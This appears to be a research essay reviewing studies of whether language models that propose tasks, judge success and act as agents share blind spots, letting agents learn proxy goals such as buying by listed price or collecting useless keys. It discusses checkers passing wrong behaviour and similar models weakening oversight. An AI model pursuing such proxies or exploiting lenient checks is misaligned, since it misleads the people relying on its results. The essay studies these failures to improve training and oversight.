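Sceptics doubt that a model will vary a feature that it takes for granted. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), an agent playing the video game Pong reached the maximum score while relying on the position of its opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent moved the wrong way and missed the ball. A model asked for varied Pong tasks might suggest faster balls or smaller paddles, but hiding the opponent would be a strange request unless someone already suspected the shortcut.

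Showing a model the agent's mistakes makes the search easier, but only after the mistakes have occurred. *TRACE* (2026) prompts a language model to write a training environment for a particular skill. The prompt includes a description of what the agent does wrong, what it should do instead, and examples of the failure. An agent that pursues a proxy goal may make no mistakes on its existing tasks, so there would be no failures to describe. Someone would first have to test it under conditions that expose the proxy.

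Designers could partly answer the sceptics by listing features such as position, colour and lighting, and having a program, rather than the language model, vary each one independently in every task. If the program placed a red cup at random in one of the 18 table cells that RoboGene uses, the cup would be away from its usual cell in 17 of every 18 tasks. Those tasks would separate the cup from its position even if nobody knew that the robot relied on position. This protects against proxies based on the listed features, but the model would still have to vary any others.

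No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether goal sets written by a language model remove a known proxy. Nait El Barj and Sautory come closest, but they built the new mazes themselves and did not train the agent in them. The minimax regret experiments used levels from generators that researchers wrote by hand. The RoboGene and DIVE teams trained policies on tasks written by language models, but neither team tested for a particular proxy.

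## Do the goal proposer, the success checker and the agent share blind spots?

A goal proposer rarely varies a feature it treats as given, so the agent may learn a proxy that depends on that feature. The success checker could still fail an agent that follows the proxy, or the agent could avoid it by starting training with better habits than its tasks require. Both are less likely when the same language model, or several closely related ones, fill all three roles.

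### One assumption in three roles

Suppose designers train a web agent to shop. When a user asks for the cheapest one-litre kettle, the intended goal is to spend as little as possible in total. The proxy is to buy the kettle with the lowest listed price. The two goals lead to different purchases only when delivery charges change which kettle is cheapest, for example when kettle A costs $18 plus $7 for delivery and kettle B costs $20 with free delivery.

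A goal proposer that ignores delivery charges might write hundreds of shopping tasks about products that ship free. An agent pursuing the proxy goal would earn full reward on all of them, so by the formal condition in the previous section, training on these tasks cannot distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

Suppose a task with kettles A and B turns up by chance, and the agent buys A. A success checker with the same assumption gives a reward of 1 because A has the lowest listed price. It would have given 0 for buying B. Training on this task therefore reinforces the agent's use of listed price as a proxy, which the task should have corrected.

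Even with a correct checker, an agent built on a similar model may go by listed price from the start and never buy B. If the agent is trained only by imitating its own successful attempts, it learns nothing from a task at which it never succeeds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the goal proposer, the success checker and the agent each have a wrong assumption about 10% of the kinds of task. If their assumptions are unrelated, the proposer and checker are both right about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the kinds that the agent gets wrong, so training has a chance to correct the agent on those. If all three have the same wrong assumptions, that share is zero. The agent's success rate in training would not reveal the problem, because the checker would pass the agent's mistakes.

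### Claude as proposer and judge

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. Its models are long outdated, so its scores are only of historical interest. In the main version, Claude 3 Sonnet received little more than the name of a website, such as Amazon, and proposed tasks for it. An agent built on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, attempted the tasks by clicking and typing. Claude then looked at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The agent learned to imitate the attempts that Claude had passed.

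PAE did not test the tasks before practice, so Claude's verdict was the only filter. Claude also influenced how the agent behaved at the start of practice, because the agent had imitated Claude's demonstrations on other websites.

The clearest evidence of a gain comes from WebArena Easy, where people wrote or rewrote the 208 tasks and programs check success. The smaller LLaVA agent improved from 18.0% to 24.6%. On a second benchmark, WebVoyager, it improved from 14.9% to 22.3%, and a larger agent improved from 22.2% to 33.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet graded both the training attempts and the WebVoyager attempts, so it could have made the same errors in both. When people checked 200 attempts per method, they disagreed with Claude on 8.6% of attempts, but their overall success rates differed from Claude's by only 1.7 points on average. The gains are therefore mostly real, though a rare error like the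 one about delivery could easily go unnoticed among the disagreements.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues also replaced Claude as both proposer and checker with Qwen2VL-7B, a small model that completed only 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks itself. The agent still reached 23.1%. A model can evidently propose and judge useful tasks that it cannot carry out, so it need not have the same weaknesses as a checker that it has as an agent.

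### Checks written in code

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, 2025) used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as proposer, checker and agent, but made it write its checks as code. The model first tries out the available tools, for example by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes an instruction, a program that tests for success, an example solution, and three failure cases, which are plausible attempts that should not pass. The system runs the program on all four attempts and keeps the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, it kept 5.2% of tasks.

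The researchers trained the model on 800 such tasks per setting and tested it on existing benchmarks. For comparison, they trained it with a version of PAE in which the same Llama model proposed tasks without exploring first and judged the results by reading them.

| Benchmark | Before training | PAE | Self-challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
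| Shop customer service | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline customer service | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

A weak model that set its own tasks and judged success by reading therefore gained almost nothing on average. The judging may have caused much of the problem. When the agent instead imitated all of a larger Llama model's attempts, with no checker, training on PAE's tasks worked nearly as well as training on the self-challenging ones (30.1% against 32.2%). But the larger model's demonstrations may have made up for poor tasks.

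One of the researchers inspected attempts at tasks from each version of the filter to see what each part did. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of wrong passes, because lenient checking code is easy to satisfy and so was more likely to get through the filter. Sometimes an agent could pass by doing nothing. Adding the failure cases eliminated wrong passes in the sample, but many attempts still failed unfairly because the instruction left something out, such as which order to return.

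This is good evidence that code can catch careless checks, but code may not catch a shared assumption. The filter tests whether the parts of a task agree, and the same model writes every part. For the kettle task, the model could write a program that looks for the lowest listed price, a solution that buys A, and failure cases that buy kettles with higher listed prices, and the task would pass the filter. A program can omit part of its own instruction, as OMNI's code for slicing a potato did by never checking for the knife.

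In PAE, checking success with code worked worse than having Claude judge screenshots. Claude often wrote checks that required the agent to reach a web address that did not exist, which made most tasks impossible to learn. The self-challenging filter would probably have removed these checks, since no example solution could pass them.

The filter can also narrow the goal set. With Llama-3.1-8B, solutions to the shop tasks that passed the filter varied less in length than solutions to the original proposals. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the spread hardly changed. A weak model may be unable to write working solutions for its more unusual tasks, in which case the agent never practises them.

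### Exploring before writing goals

*CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) starts without a list of tasks. A language model explores the environment, preferring actions it has no record of trying in similar states. Another model call picks out sequences of actions that achieved something and describes each as a goal. An agent then attempts each goal, and a judge decides whether it met the goal and roughly followed the original steps. CuES rewrites the accepted goals to give more or less help, creating easier and harder versions.

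(The paper uses the term "proxy goals" for all the goals that CuES generates, because they stand in for the unknown goals that users will later have. In this sense, a proxy goal can be exactly what the designers want.)

With the standard settings, 61.6% of goals passed the check in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, but only 16.7% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After reinforcement learning on the accepted goals, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 14.3% to 45.2% on AppWorld's test tasks, from 23.7% to 64.1% on WebShop's, and from 31.5% to 44.2% on a benchmark of tool use. These comparisons are with the same model before training, so they don't separate the benefit of these goals from the benefit of any practice in the environment.

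Exploration could help with the kettles, because a model that continues to the checkout page will encounter the delivery charge and might write a task about it. But it still has to treat the charge as relevant. If it buys A and describes this as buying the cheapest kettle, the goal matches the steps, and the judge has no grounds to reject them. The generator, judge and agent in CuES were all Qwen models, and Mai and colleagues did not test whether a judge from another family would have rejected different goals.

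CuES can also start from a list of concepts drawn from a description of the environment. In WebShop, this made the goals less repetitive, with the average similarity between neighbouring goals falling from 0.68 to 0.56. It also moved them further from the benchmark's tasks, which may be good or bad depending on what users will ask for.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most direct evidence on shared blind spots comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more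 of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture.

Overall accuracy complicates such comparisons, since two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

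Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and c_exp is the value expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%, of the questions. If the two models agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and the maximum is 1.

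Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with capability. All nine judges tested also tended to give higher scores to free-text answers from models more similar to themselves. The correlation between these scores and κ remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency and attribute it to judges marking a wrong answer as correct when they would have given that answer themselves, which is the mistake the kettle checker makes.

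Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger model gained more when the two models' errors were less similar before training. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy. This suggests that a model can learn more from a supervisor that makes different errors, though the supervisors here supplied answers rather than goals.

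Models sometimes choose the same wrong answer because almost everyone finds it plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Across ten benchmarks, pairs from a group of 38 models still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted.

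### Would mixing model families help?

The evidence suggests that taking the goal proposer, checker and agent from different companies does little on its own to reduce shared blind spots. In the study by Kim and colleagues, sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points to agreement on errors on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

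*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a sense of what such correlations cost. In estimation problems, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between different models. If N answers have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth 1.10, and thirty from different models only 1.65. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

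In some settings, models from the same family perform more alike. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that vision-language models' results on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the larger of two Qwen judges made errors more like those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than those of the smaller Qwen judge. Second opinions helped most when a hesitant model worked with a decisive one, regardless of family. Designers would do better to measure whether two models make different errors than to infer it from their families.

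Mixing models should help more with proposing goals than with checking them, because a goal set can include every model's suggestions, even those only one model makes, while a checker must reach one verdict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often confirmed the error.

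Even so, GPT-4o and Gemini each used only about a quarter of RoboGene's listed skills, so pooling their goals would cover at most about half the list.

In PAE, Zhou, Yang and colleagues always used the same model as proposer and judge, so they did not directly test mixing models across the two roles. The LLaVA agent did about as well with Claude in both roles (24.6%) as with a large Qwen model (26.0%).

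### From shared answers to missing goals

Results from question answering apply fairly well to success checkers, because a checker also has to decide whether something is correct. They are much less informative about goal proposers, because writing goals has no single right answer. A model can answer every question about delivery charges correctly and still never write a task about them.

Open-ended writing is a closer match to proposing goals. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 real requests with many good answers, including requests for ideas, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, with a smaller group of responses comparing it to a weaver.

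But those numbers overstate how often models share ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) found that two responses to the same request can get a high similarity score even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity, but neither study compared the models with people.

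In a new set of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5% mentioned a river, but 36 other comparisons appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt made responses more varied. This suggests that some of a goal proposer's apparent blind spots are goals it proposes rarely rather than never. Designers could bring out these goals with better prompts or a rule that favours neglected goals.

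Similarity in open-ended answers and similarity in errors also seem to be largely unrelated. Tieman and Markou found that the pairs of models whose open-ended answers were most alike in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as the least similar pairs. A team therefore cannot assume that two models with different errors on a benchmark will omit different goals.

### A key that opens nothing

An agent can also start out drawn to something its task does not require. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, move through small mazes to a goal square, with the whole maze shown to it as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless.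 The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The detours behind the 75% figure were rare. About 97% of the agent's moves were optimal, and only about 2% were detours towards the key. Some wrong moves would lead that way by chance. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, where an even split between the routes would give 50%. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

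Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. The prompt also explained keys and doors, which may have made the key seem important. Either way, collecting keys never earned the agent a reward in the maze, whereas in the Keys and Chests world a key-collecting proxy could develop during training.

A goal proposer with the same association would probably rarely write tasks with useless keys, though the experiment did not test this. In stories and games, a key usually opens something, so a model asked for maze tasks would probably add a door or chest to match. An agent that always collects keys would then do well on nearly every task. Exploration might not help, because a system like CuES could turn picking up a useless key into the goal "pick up the key" and reward it.

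The main reason to doubt that the proposer and the agent share blind spots is that acting and writing are different activities. A model that drifts towards keys in a maze may still easily invent decoys when asked. In earlier experiments, models' ratings of tasks likewise differed from their choices. Designers could also bypass the association with keys by having a program add a useless key to a random half of the mazes.

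### Starting from tasks that people wrote

Human-written examples can introduce cases that a model would not propose on its own. Zhou, Levine and colleagues wrote five example tasks for each set of calculation tools, such as a travel planner and a message decoder, and prompted the same Llama model to write more like them. An agent trained on 800 of the resulting tasks did better on the benchmark than one trained on 800 self-challenging tasks. However, the researchers also designed the examples to resemble the test tasks, gave the model more detailed documentation and inspected the results, so the human examples may explain only part of the improvement.

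A lighter form of human input helped less. In PAE, adding ten screenshots per website from people's own browsing raised success on WebArena Easy from 24.6% to 25.7%, or about two tasks in 208. People also have blind spots, as shown by the RoboGene experts' narrow range of tasks and the descriptions that misled ELLM's captioner. An example with kettles A and B would show the goal proposer delivery charges, but someone would have to think of writing it.
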